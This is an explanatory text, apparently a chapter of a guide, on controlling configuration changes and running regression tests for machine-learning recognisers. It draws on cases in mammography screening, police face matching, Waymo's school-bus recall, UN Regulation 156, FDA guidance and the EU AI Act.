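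The test used stored images, so it affected no patients. In live use, a tripled call-back rate would have been easy to notice. An upgrade that lowered the scores would be more dangerous. The call-back rate would fall, which would look like an improvement, and the missed cancers might not be discovered for months or years.

Finding the right threshold after an upgrade is also slow. So few women with cancer had been screened on the new software that the researchers had to give Kheiron 35 extra cancer cases from one machine to make the calculation more stable. A site that upgrades all its machines on the same day starts with no local cancer cases from the new version.

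### Calibration

Calibration tells the software how a sensor's measurements correspond to the world, including which way a camera points. If a garage refits a camera one degree off to the side, the picture looks normal and the network may draw its boxes as well as before. But the car has to convert each box into a position on the road. For a pedestrian 80 metres away, the error is

80 × tan 1° ≈ 1.4 metres,

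which can be enough to place someone who is stepping into the lane on the pavement. The confidence score gives no warning, because the network was right that there is a pedestrian in the image.

Systems that combine sensors can also fail if the sensors' forward directions no longer match. A radar and a camera may then report the same pedestrian at two positions, and a rule that accepts only objects both sensors confirm could reject a correct detection.

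### Decoding, resizing and arithmetic

Before an image reaches the network, software usually has to decode it from a compressed file and resize it. Two programs can both do this acceptably and still produce slightly different pixels. *SysNoise* (2023), a benchmark by researchers at Yale, Beihang University and the AI company SenseTime, measured how such differences affect a model's performance. The team trained more than 20 models with one set of tools, then switched tools for the test while keeping the models and images the same.

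A JPEG file stores an image as wave patterns that the decoder adds together. Some libraries use a faster version of this calculation that loses some image quality, and small differences between libraries' cosine functions also change the pixel values.

Resizing an image involves estimating pixel values between the original ones. The simplest method copies the nearest pixel, while the bilinear method takes a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels. Methods with the same name can differ between libraries. One network trained with the Pillow library was 76.6% accurate when images were resized with Pillow's bilinear method. Its accuracy fell to 75.3% with the bilinear method from another library, OpenCV, and to 72.1% with OpenCV's nearest-pixel method.

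Training normally uses 32-bit numbers, but some chips accept only 16-bit numbers or 8-bit integers, so the network's weights have to be rounded. An 8-bit integer has 256 possible values. If a layer's weights lie between −1 and 1, the available values are about 0.008 apart, and rounding can move each weight by up to 0.004. Many of these errors cancel out, but if the rest lower a pedestrian's score from 0.450 to 0.446, the score falls below SMIRK's threshold.

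The table shows the losses, in percentage points, for ResNet-50, a widely used network, on two tasks. It was 76.4% accurate at classifying photographs, and a detector built on it had an average precision of 37.4%.

| Change after training | Loss in classification | Loss in detection |
|---|---|---|
| Image decoder, average | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Resizing method, average | 0.75 | 1.12 |
| Resizing method, worst | 1.69 | 3.15 |
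| Colour conversion | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Rounding in pooling layers | 1.24 | 3.14 |
| Method of enlarging internal features | – | 1.66 |
| Box calculation | – | 2.39 |
| All changes together | 3.95 | 10.67 |

Pooling layers shrink the network's internal picture by keeping the largest value in each small window. When the windows don't fit the width exactly, some hardware ignores the leftover strip and some adds an extra window to cover it. Software also varies in whether it adds 1 when it converts the network's output into a box. Both conventions are common, but using the wrong one lowered the detector's score by more than two points.

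Most of the losses are small on their own, but together they left ResNet-50 less accurate than the smaller ResNet-34 running with its original tools. The effects also aren't additive. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic reduced accuracy by 0.06 points by itself but by 1.09 points when the other changes were already in place. A team that approves each change separately because its loss is negligible can therefore end up with a combined loss too large to ignore.

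Small networks, which manufacturers choose for cheap devices, generally lost more points. A network designed for a microcontroller lost 9.97 points with all the changes and 9.31 with the worst resizing method alone. Robustness to one change also did not reliably predict robustness to another. Swin-Tiny, which has a newer type of architecture, lost less than ResNet-50 from a different decoder (0.18 points compared with 0.98) but more from colour conversion (1.21 compared with 0.09).

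The team tried several general remedies, with little success. Adjusting the network to new images during use increased ResNet-50's average loss due to a different decoder from 0.98 to 4.81 points. Training with a randomly chosen resizing method at each step worked better. Accuracy then stayed between 75.8% and 76.4% on all six resizing methods tested, compared with 72.1% to 76.6% after training with Pillow's bilinear method alone. This training protects against changes the developer can list in advance.

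The benchmark's figures are from 2023 and don't predict how a current product will perform. The team deliberately left out the extra training that can prepare a network for 8-bit arithmetic, so a careful conversion could do better. A real chip may also differ from the training system in ways that the benchmark didn't include. Average accuracy can also hide changes. If a new chip turns 30 of 1,000 answers from right to wrong and 29 others from wrong to right, the average falls by only 0.1 percentage points, although 59 answers have changed.

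### New weights with an old threshold

Retraining can change every score, so a better model can perform worse at the old threshold. Suppose a car brakes when its pedestrian score exceeds 0.448. The old version of the model gives empty scenes scores of up to 0.40 and pedestrians at least 0.50. The new version gives empty scenes up to 0.60 and pedestrians at least 0.80. It separates the two more clearly, but if the threshold stays the same, the car will brake for some empty roads.

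The same problem arises when an organisation buys a new algorithm. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the face-matching software behind the Police National Database, which British police use to identify unknown people in photographs. In a footnote to *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the laboratory warns that thresholds for different algorithms are not directly comparable. According to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*, South Wales Police uses a threshold of 0.64 with its current facial-recognition algorithm and Essex Police uses one of 55. Comparing these numbers does not show which force is stricter.

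Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, plans to make a new algorithm available for searches in 2027. The new algorithm will need its own threshold, based on its own test results.

### The threshold as a safety setting

Changing the threshold can alter a system's behaviour as much as installing a new model, although it involves no new code and may take only seconds. A face search of the police database, for example, returns the people whose photographs score above the threshold for similarity to the submitted one. The database contains about 19 million custody photographs, and forces run about 25,000 face searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

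The National Physical Laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers and a test database of about 180,000 custody images. The table shows how often a search found a person who was in the database, and how often it returned somebody when the right person was not in it.

| Threshold | Right person found | False match, everyone | False match, Black women | False match, white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
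| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

Changing the threshold affects both how many errors the software makes and who they affect. Lowering it from 0.85 to 0.80 finds 1.6 more people in every 100, but makes false matches more than ten times as common, and the extra false matches mostly affect some groups. Raising the threshold creates a different inequality. At 0.90, the software found 98% of Asian people who were in the database, 91% of white people and 87% of Black people.

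Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

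A later official inspection confirmed that the council had raised the threshold and then lowered it. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that the inspectors dated the reversal to November 2024. The data-protection regulator learned of the bias only about a year later, according to the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

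Nobody has published how many of the lost matches were correct, so the fall from 56% to 14% does not show whether the reversal was justified. The forces argue that a match is only a lead and that trained staff check every one. The inspectors found that investigators did not always look for other evidence before acting on a match. About a third of officers either wrongly believed that a match meets the legal requirement for evidence of identification or were unsure whether it does. The inspectors could not establish whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests.

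The authorities refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use, but the Home Office summary states that, at the operational setting, a search finds a person who is in the database more than 99% of the time. In the laboratory's test, the system achieved that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower.

The same threshold also has different effects on databases of different sizes. If each of *N* stored photographs has a chance *q* of producing a false match, and these chances are independent, then

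probability of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ.

The live database is about 105 times as large as the test database, so at a threshold of 0.85, a false-match rate of 0.2% in the test would become about 19%. This estimate is rough, because the test database had equal numbers of men and women from three ethnic groups, and police photographs are often worse than the volunteers' were. But it shows that adding photographs can change the system's error rate even if the software and threshold stay the same, so the database should count as part of the configuration too.

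An organisation should therefore treat a new threshold as a new configuration and test it afresh for each group that its errors could affect. South Wales Police's policy partly meets this standard by allowing a lower threshold only "with a full rationale".

### Cars that drove on past school buses

The change can also be in software that uses the recogniser's output. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for such a bus and then drove on too early.

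NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes this to an interaction between two pieces of software. Waymo had earlier given its cars features to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the error could happen as follows:

1. The car slowed or stopped for the school bus.
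2. The new prediction method led the software to conclude that the car might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
3. The older features made the car move on to get out of the way, while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

The car was already yielding to the bus when it made this error, so the fault was in the prediction and in how the software used it, not in object detection. As with the flooded road in San Antonio, a better detector would not have helped.

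Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. On 22 September, in the first known event, which Waymo found through its own monitoring, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in such cases, identified the cause and wrote a correction. On 30 October, its Field Safety Committee decided to release the correction outside the normal schedule. Waymo validated the correction and installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. Its Safety Board decided on a formal recall on 2 December, after every affected car had received the new software.

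The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the behaviour, for events between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions. After the correction, staying stopped for a school bus takes priority over moving out of another vehicle's way. NHTSA's recall report does not mention a return to the old prediction method.

The staged installation made it harder for outsiders to judge whether the correction worked. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 incidents, according to TTNews' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, including one in which a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the bus was still in the road. Five incidents came after Waymo told the district, in a letter of 5 November, that software updates were in place. Some of the cars in those five may not have had the correction yet,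 since Waymo was still installing it until 17 November. During such a rollout two configurations are in service at once, so an incident is weak evidence about either unless investigators know which version the car was running.

### Parts that meet their own specifications

Nobody has shown that any part was broken in these cases. Grampian's mammography machines met the national quality standards, the human readers did as well after the upgrade as before, and the AI was unchanged. The police used the same face-matching algorithm at both thresholds. Waymo's recall report describes no malfunction in the company's prediction method or bus features, so both may well have passed their own tests, though the report doesn't give the requirements for either.

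The gap lies between one part's specification and what the next part needs. Let *S* be the set of outputs that the first part's specification allows, and *I* the set of inputs for which somebody tuned the second part. The two are safe together if

*S* ⊆ *I*,

meaning that every permitted output of the first part is an input the second part can handle. In Grampian, *S* was roughly the set of images good enough for a radiologist. For the threshold of 0.2712, *I* was the set of images that resembled those from software version 1.7. Images from version 1.8 belonged to *S* but not to *I*, so a quality check on the machine would have passed while the AI called back three times as many women.

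Manufacturers usually write down *S*, because they have to sell the part. *I* often exists only in the data used to tune the next part. Nobody can describe *I* completely for a neural network, but a team can record measurable signs that the input still belongs to it. Grampian could have recorded that the AI should call back between 8% and 14% of women each month. Every upgraded machine would have fallen outside that range in its first full month on the new software.

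## Configuration control: what to record and who approves a change

An unusual call-back rate shows that something has changed, but not what. To find the cause, an organisation has to know exactly which configuration was running before the change and which after. Configuration management is the practice of recording each configuration and controlling who may change it. Engineers developed it for missiles and aircraft.

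### Five activities

Configuration management traditionally consists of identification, baselining, change control, status accounting and audit.

Identification means deciding which items belong to the configuration and giving every version of each a unique name. A network's weights are millions of numbers stored in a file, and two different versions can have the same file name. Engineers therefore identify each version by its hash, a short string calculated from the file's contents with a standard formula. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, so two files with the same hash are, for practical purposes, identical. A different hash doesn't show how much the model's behaviour has changed. A record of the training data and code can't replace the hash, because the 50 classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues trained on the same data with the same code behaved differently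 on unusual images.

Baselining means approving one set of versions and attaching the test evidence to it. In the Grampian test, the supplier set one threshold for each version of the mammography machines' software, which in effect created two baselines.

Change control requires a written request, an analysis of the consequences and a decision by a named person before anyone alters a baseline. For a recogniser, change control has to cover items that staff may think of as mere settings, such as the threshold.

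Status accounting tracks which configuration ran on which unit, and when. Waymo's fleet ran two configurations at once while the company was installing its school-bus correction. If every car logs its configuration ID, investigators can tell which version was involved in an incident.

An audit checks that the installed system matches the approved record. For ordinary software, the auditor can do most of this by comparing files. A recogniser with the right weights can still give different answers because of a new chip or image library, so the auditor also has to run some known inputs through the installed system and compare the outputs with those in the approved record.

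### The manifest

A manifest lists everything in a baseline. The one below is an invented example for the pedestrian detector that its developer wants to move from a dry city to a snowy one.

| Item | Approved value | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Release 7, hash 5e1c… | Hash of the stored dataset |
| Training code | Version 4.2, random seed 17 | Code archive |
| Weights | Hash 9b3d… | The car calculates it at start-up |
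| Preprocessing | Bilinear resizing, image library 11.2 | Software inventory |
| Precision and chip | 8-bit integers, chip model K4 | The car reads it at start-up |
| Threshold | 0.45 | The car reads it at start-up |
| Camera | Model C2, firmware 3.1 | The camera reports it |
| Calibration | At most 0.1° off, renewed within 12 months | Each car's service record |
| Connected software | Tracker 2.8, brake control 5.0, October maps | Software inventory |
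| Operating domain | Dry city, day and night | Dispatch rules |
| Evidence | Test report 118 | Safety case |

Calibration differs from car to car, so the manifest contains only a limit on the angle, and each car has its own record of the measured angle and the date. Putting every car's angle in the manifest would give each car a separate baseline. The developer should set the limit according to how much an error affects the output. For example, an error of 0.1° shifts the estimated position of a pedestrian 80 metres away by about 14 centimetres.

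The developer can also hash the manifest itself. The hash gives the whole configuration one short identifier, which the cars can record in their logs. It changes whenever any line of the manifest changes.

### Which evidence assumed the old value?

An impact analysis starts from the safety case. For each piece of evidence *e*, the team lists the configuration items whose values it assumed. Call this list dep(*e*). If a proposed change alters the set of items Δ, the team has to reconsider

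*R*(Δ) = all evidence *e* for which dep(*e*) and Δ have at least one item in common.

The result puts the change in one of three classes:

- **Record only.** *R*(Δ) is empty. Changing the format of a maintenance report is an example, provided that no other software reads the report.
- **Partial retest.** The change affects some of the evidence, and the team can explain why the rest still holds.
- **Full revalidation.** The change affects most of the evidence on accuracy, or nobody can put a limit on its effects, or it extends the operating domain.

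The method depends on complete lists of dependencies, and people forget some. Waymo's new prediction method caused trouble through its effect on older features for getting out of a bus's way. Someone analysing only the prediction software could easily have missed this. The team should therefore trace each change to everything that uses the altered output, and choose the stricter class when in doubt.

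The team should also compare the new configuration with the last one that passed a full test, because changes that are harmless one at a time can do harm together, as in the *SysNoise* tests.

### A new camera and a new threshold

Suppose the developer proposes two separate changes to the baseline in the manifest. One replaces the camera with a new model. The other raises the threshold from 0.45 to 0.70 to reduce unnecessary braking.

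| Evidence in the safety case | New camera | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards and acceptable error rates | Check for new hazards | Check that the new balance of errors is acceptable |
| How well scores rank pedestrians above empty scenes | Repeat | Keep |
| Sensitivity and specificity for each slice | Repeat | Recalculate |
| Camera alignment | Repeat | Keep |
| Monitor for unfamiliar images | Repeat | Keep |
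| Braking tests of the whole chain | Repeat | Repeat those with pedestrians |
| Tests of the brake hardware | Keep | Keep |
| **Class** | **Full revalidation** | **Partial retest** |

Stored images are of little help in testing the new camera because they all came from the old one. The developer can mount both cameras on the same cars and record the same streets at the same time, so that differences in score come from the cameras and their slightly different positions rather than from weather or traffic. If a new threshold can't correct for these differences, the developer will probably have to retrain the system, which adds the weights to the list of changes.

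Changing a camera doesn't always require full revalidation. If the manufacturer altered only the plastic housing, the team could check the alignment, compare images from both versions and keep the rest of the evidence. To justify keeping it, the team needs the manufacturer's written description of the change, because two cameras with the same part number can have different image sensors.

The threshold change takes much less work to test. A threshold acts on scores the network has already calculated, so a team that stored the score of every test image can recalculate sensitivity and specificity in minutes. The scores must come from the current configuration, and from cases the team didn't use to choose the new threshold.

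Stored scores don't show how the threshold change affects the rest of the chain. Suppose the tracker passes a pedestrian to the brakes only after detections in three successive frames. In the earlier example, the same change lowered sensitivity from 90% to 80%. If frames were independent, the chance of three detections in a row would fall from 0.9³, about 73%, to 0.8³, about 51%. Real frames are correlated, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show how a loss of ten points in the network can become a larger loss at the brakes, so the team has to repeat the braking tests with pedestrians.

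### Who approves

The person who wants a change shouldn't be the only one to approve it. For a "record only" change, a second engineer can check that the class is right. A partial retest needs a decision by both the person responsible for the safety case and someone from the site who knows how people use the output. A full revalidation should go back to the body that originally approved the system.

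A threshold change is technically small but deserves senior attention, because it determines which errors people will have to accept. When British police chiefs reversed their higher face-matching threshold, the main consideration on record was the loss of leads. If the rules had required someone to represent the people affected by errors, the chiefs would at least have heard both sides of the trade-off.

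The brake manufacturer Haldex sells a system for managing trailer software in which a user in the field requests a change and someone at the vehicle manufacturer approves or declines it. A company representative told The Brake Report that this leaves an auditable record but is slower, since it needs a data connection and a person to respond. He also said some manufacturers could keep their records in "an advanced Excel sheet". According to Haldex, users of such a sheet would get no automatic notice of updates and might not know that any existed.

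An organisation also needs an emergency route for approving changes. A duty manager should be able to switch the system off or narrow its domain at once and explain the decision afterwards. New software should still pass its essential tests before release, even if the approving committee meets the same night.

### When someone else makes the change

A hospital or car company can't control a change it doesn't know about. Its first protection is a contract that requires the supplier to announce updates in advance, describe what they alter and provide sample outputs from the new version. The customer also needs the right to postpone an update until testing is finished. Vehicle cybersecurity has a precedent. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a guide from the British approval authority, explains that manufacturers must pass security requirements on to suppliers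 whose parts could create a risk, and that official guidance suggests using contracts to do so. The same contracts could cover changes that affect recognition.

A contract that requires notice of updates fails when a technician installs one without telling the right department, so the recogniser should also check versions automatically. A mammography AI could read the machine's software version from the details stored with every image, and withhold its result if the version isn't in the manifest. The check needs almost no resources, and in Grampian it would have flagged the first image from each upgraded machine.

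Version numbers are only as reliable as the supplier who assigns them. A company that runs its model on its own servers can replace it without changing any number the customer sees. The customer can detect many such changes by running a fixed reference set of inputs every day and comparing the scores with those from the baseline. If *s*ᵢ is the score of input *i*, the check raises an alarm when

the largest |*s*ᵢ(today) − *s*ᵢ(baseline)| > ε.

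The tolerance ε allows for harmless variation. Some chips add numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the rounding slightly. The team can run the baseline 100 times on each approved type of chip and set ε just above the largest difference it sees.

Comparing individual scores is better than comparing averages, because increases and decreases can cancel out. It's also better than comparing only final decisions, because a small test set may not include any that the update reverses. If an update reverses 1% of decisions, a set of 200 independent inputs has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) of including at least one reversal. If it reverses 0.1%, the chance is about 18%. Many updates shift the scores of most images a little, so comparing scores can reveal a change even if every decision in the set stays the same. The set should include inputs from every important slice, with some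 close to the threshold, where a small shift is most likely to alter a decision. The customer should keep the images private so that the supplier can't tune the system to them.

A stored image enters the chain after the sensor, so this check can't detect a change in the sensor. In Grampian, a daily run of old mammograms would have given the same scores before and after the upgrade. Detecting a sensor change requires a physical reference. Mammography staff already X-ray test blocks with known structures, called phantoms, to check image quality, and a car could photograph a fixed board at its depot every morning. Light and wear make these images vary more than stored ones, so the tolerance must be wider. A network trained on mammograms may also respond to a phantom in ways that don't predict its response to a patient's image.

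### What the law required in December 2026

UN Regulation 156 governs software updates for cars, lorries, trailers and some farm vehicles in the countries that apply it. The United States isn't a party to the underlying agreement, so the regulation doesn't govern Waymo's American fleet. The original 2021 text, which Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156* reproduces, counts a change of "configuration parameters" as part of a software update, so a new threshold sent to a car would appear to qualify.

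The manufacturer must first show that it has a sound system for managing updates, for which it receives a certificate valid for up to three years. For each update, the manufacturer must record the configuration before and after, identify other systems that depend on the updated one, and confirm that the update is compatible with the last known configuration of each target vehicle. It must also assess whether the existing test results still cover the vehicle, much like the impact analysis described above. An over-the-air update that requires someone to recalibrate a sensor can go ahead only when a person with that skill is present or in control.

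The regulation identifies software mainly by the RXSWIN, a number that stands for all the software relevant to one type of approval. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, a page in a database of vehicle rules, explains that the X stands for the number of another UN regulation, so RX79SWIN covers steering. An auditable register links each RXSWIN to its software versions and to their hashes or similar checks. An inspector can read the number from a standard port in the car, unless the manufacturer declares the software versions separately.

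Under the 2021 text, the manufacturer must change an RXSWIN only when a software change leads to a new or extended approval. A retrained pedestrian detector might therefore keep its old RXSWIN if the manufacturer and the authority judged that the approval still covered it. Anyone investigating a crash needs the register and the car's exact software versions as well as the RXSWIN.

Amendments that strengthen the rules on using the RXSWIN became binding on 4 June 2026 for all parties that apply the regulation, according to the United Nations' *Amendements au Règlement de l’ONU n° 156* (2026). A proposal from May 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would add software identification to the separate regulations on braking, emergency braking and lane keeping. In February, the manufacturers' association OICA had questioned whether such additions were worthwhile and warned of circular references between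 regulations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026). In the EU, the duties have applied since July 2026 to new complete vehicles whose makers send updates that affect approved characteristics. They will apply from July 2029 to vehicles that several companies build in stages.

Regulation 156 controls the update process and leaves performance standards to other rules. The manufacturer must confirm that an update passed its tests, but the regulation doesn't specify how many pedestrians a detector must find. Its rule on restoring the previous version applies to updates that fail or stop halfway. It doesn't seem to cover a detector that installs correctly but misses more people than the one it replaced.

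In the United States, a medical device manufacturer can get some changes approved in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with its application to market the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application for each. Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists the contents the agency recommends: the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact.

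The FDA published final guidance in December 2024 and the current version, also final, in August 2025. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that it applies to all three main routes to market and includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new submission. For a mammography system like the one in Grampian, a plan might cover new thresholds for future versions of a machine's software. It would have to specify how many cancers the test must include and how many the system may miss. If an upgrade made the scores less accurate at ranking patients, so that no threshold met the limit on missed cancers, the company couldn't release it under the plan.

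The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". This is a change made after the system has entered the market that the provider didn't foresee in its original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial, so the Act in effect allows these changes to be approved in advance.

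These duties had not yet taken effect in December 2026. After a postponement, they start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, which include many kinds of remote biometric identification. For AI in products under certain EU safety laws, they start on 2 August 2028. The Act excludes purely military systems and leaves cars and aircraft mainly to their own approval rules.

This definition also matters to customers. If an organisation makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system it bought, the Act treats the organisation as the provider, with the provider's duties. An operator that sets a threshold outside the range in the supplier's documentation could become the provider in this way, though whether a particular change is substantial depends on the case.

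### Approving a range of changes or each one

Manufacturers and regulators disagree about how much should be approved in advance. The main argument for approving a range of changes in advance is that companies can fix faults sooner. If Waymo's school-bus correction had waited 12 weeks for an outside review, and citations had continued at the earlier rate of 12 in about seven weeks, there would have been about 20 more, unless the company had kept its cars away from the buses. Slow approval also encourages companies to save up changes for one large release, which makes the cause of any new problem harder to find.

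A plan can also improve the evidence. The manufacturer has to choose its test and pass mark before seeing how the new version performs, so it can't pick whichever measure looks best afterwards.

However, the fast process that released Waymo's correction had also released the fault. A reviewer might have asked how the new prediction method would affect the older bus features. But a reviewer who relied on Waymo's own tests could have missed the problem too, so the value of reapproval depends on how often outsiders find faults the developer missed. That is hard to measure from public records because faults caught in review rarely become reported incidents.

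Drift by small steps is a more specific danger. Suppose a plan allows each version to be at most δ less accurate than the one before:

*A*(*c*ₖ, *D*) ≥ *A*(*c*ₖ₋₁, *D*) − δ.

With sensitivity as the measure and δ at half a percentage point, ten updates can reduce sensitivity from 90% to 85% without breaking the rule once. The remedy is to compare every version with the original baseline:

*A*(*c*ₖ, *D*) ≥ *A*(*c*₀, *D*) − δ.

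The total loss on the plan's measure and domain then cannot exceed half a point. A separate limit for each important slice keeps the manufacturer from giving up night-time accuracy to gain daytime accuracy. The plan also needs new test cases from time to time, because a developer who tests successive versions on the same images will tend to keep versions that happen to do well on those images.

With those protections, advance approval is reasonable for changes whose effects a fixed test can measure, such as a new threshold for a known scanner. It is less suitable for a new kind of sensor or a wider operating domain, because the manufacturer can't specify an adequate test before it knows how the new conditions cause errors. Changes that only restrict a system, such as keeping cars off flooded roads, shouldn't have to wait for approval.

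Returning to an earlier version needs a check first, because the cameras may have received new firmware since that version was approved. The old weights and the new firmware would then form a configuration that nobody has tested.

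## Regression testing: comparing the new version with the old

Before approving a new version of a recogniser, an organisation needs to know which cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Average accuracy doesn't reveal them, because gains on some cases can cancel out losses on others. Regression testing compares the two versions case by case. Software engineers use it to check that an update hasn't broken something that worked.

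### The procedure

1. Freeze the test cases, their correct labels and the scoring rules.
2. Write down how large a loss is acceptable, overall and in each important slice.
3. Run the complete old and new versions on the same inputs.
4. Count the cases that the new version lost and the cases it gained.
5. Repeat the count for each slice.
6. Have someone who knows the field examine every lost case.
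7. Approve, restrict or reject the new version according to the limits from step 2.

*Alteron* (2026), a tool for comparing versions of text classifiers, stores its final test set with a hash and a manifest and reuses that set for every version. The test software also has to stay the same. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026), which covers models that learn to predict how a scene will develop, reports that the same model can pass a test under one setting of the test software and fail it under another.

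Each version should run with the threshold it would use in deployment. Otherwise the team may reject a better model because of an outdated threshold.

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, measure regression by the share of test inputs that changed from right to wrong:

negative flip rate = number of negative flips / number of test inputs.

The positive flip rate counts the inputs that changed from wrong to right. Average accuracy depends only on the difference between the two:

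new accuracy − old accuracy = positive flip rate − negative flip rate.

McNemar's test checks whether gains outnumber losses by more than chance would explain. Let *g* be the number of cases gained and *l* the number lost. The test ignores cases with the same outcome under both versions, since they don't show which version is better. If the two versions were equally good, each changed case would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. The difference *g* − *l* would then average zero, with a standard deviation of √(*g* + *l*), and the statistic

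*M* = (*g* − *l*)² / (*g* + *l*)

would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. When fewer than about 25 cases have changed, the exact coin-toss probabilities are more reliable than this approximation.

### Two versions of a mammography product

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 of a commercial product, Transpara, on 117,709 examinations from Norway's national screening programme. Transpara scores each examination from 1 to 10, where 10 means a high risk of cancer. Of the 737 cancers the programme had found at screening, the old version gave a score of 10 to 642 (87.1%) and the new version to 689 (93.5%).

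These totals give a net gain of 47 cancers, but not the number the new version lost. It scored 48 of the cancers below 10, so it could have lost anywhere from 0 to 48. If it had lost 48, it would also have gained 95, and McNemar's statistic would be 47²/143, or about 15. That is far above 3.84, so the net improvement would be statistically significant even with 48 regressions.

Larsen and colleagues also published the cross-table, which gives the actual number.

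| | New version: 10 | New version: below 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version: 10 | 631 | 11 | 642 |
| Old version: below 10 | 58 | 37 | 95 |
| Total | 689 | 48 | 737 |

The new version detected 58 cancers that the old one missed and missed 11 that the old one detected, so *M* is about 32 and the negative flip rate is 1.5%. The new version still detected most of the cancers the old one had found. If the two versions' misses had been unrelated, it would probably have missed about 42 of them (642 × 48/737).

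Ten of the 11 lost cases were invasive cancers, and six of those ten were grade 3, the grade that tends to grow fastest. Of the 45 gained invasive cancers with a known grade, only nine were grade 3. Ten tumours are too few to show that the new version is worse at detecting aggressive cancers, but they are a good reason to question the supplier. In three of the 11 lost cases, both radiologists had rated the mammogram as at least moderately suspicious, so the signs of cancer were probably visible.

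The harm from a lost case depends on how the programme uses the score. In a Swedish trial that Larsen and colleagues describe, two radiologists read examinations with a score of 10 and one radiologist read the rest. Under that rule, if the score for an examination with cancer drops from 10 to 9, one radiologist reads it instead of two. The drop matters much less if two radiologists read every examination regardless of score.

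The study also included 200 interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed within two years of a screening that had not found them. The old version gave 90 of these a score of 10 and the new version 89, but almost a quarter of the cases changed category, since 24 lost the score of 10 and 23 gained it. In 20 of the 24 lost cases, both radiologists had read the mammogram as normal, so the old version's high score might have been the only warning. The study did not check whether the AI had marked the right place, so it is unknown whether the warning would have helped.

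A non-significant result is also weak evidence that performance has stayed the same. With *n* test cases, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the change in the share detected is

(*g* − *l*)/*n* ± 1.96 × √(*g* + *l* − (*g* − *l*)²/*n*) / *n*.

For the interval cancers, the interval runs from a loss of 7.2 percentage points to a gain of 6.2. A programme that allowed a loss of at most five points couldn't conclude that the new version met that limit. For the cancers found at screening, the interval runs from a gain of 4.2 points to a gain of 8.5.

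The new version also gave 596 more cancer-free examinations a score of 10, so some of the gain in sensitivity could come from giving high scores more often. But the AUC for cancers found at screening rose from 0.949 to 0.976, so the ranking also improved. All the mammograms came from one model of Siemens machine at two centres, so a site with other machines would need its own comparison.

### Failures that an average hides

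A single test on all cases can combine an improvement on some with a deterioration on others. *Deep learning applied to standard radiographs improves detection of implant loosening* compares an algorithm with radiologists' reports on knee implants, but the same problem arises when comparing two versions of a recogniser. Only the algorithm was right for 48 patients, and only the reports were right for 24. McNemar's statistic is 8.0, in the algorithm's favour.

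Among patients with loose implants, however, only the algorithm was right in 47 cases and only the report in 13. Among those with firmly fixed implants, the counts were one and 11. The algorithm missed fewer loose implants but raised more false alarms. If the sample had included many more patients with fixed implants, the same algorithm could have done worse than the reports overall. A team should therefore run the test separately on targets and non-targets.

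Even the average for a narrow subset of cases can hide a dangerous failure. *Clinical evaluation and regression test of a commercial deep‐learning auto‐segmentation model* (Barati, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes an upgrade to RayStation, a commercial program that outlines organs on CT scans. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas uses it to plan radiotherapy. After the upgrade, the team reran the 18 to 21 cases per body region that it had used to assess the earlier version.

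For most organs, the new version agreed with the doctors' outlines about as well on average as the old one. But in one of 18 chest patients, it drew the spinal canal along the chest wall. A planner who relied on that outline could give the spinal cord too much radiation. Barati and colleagues recommend reporting such failures separately from the averages, warning clinical users, and informing the supplier.

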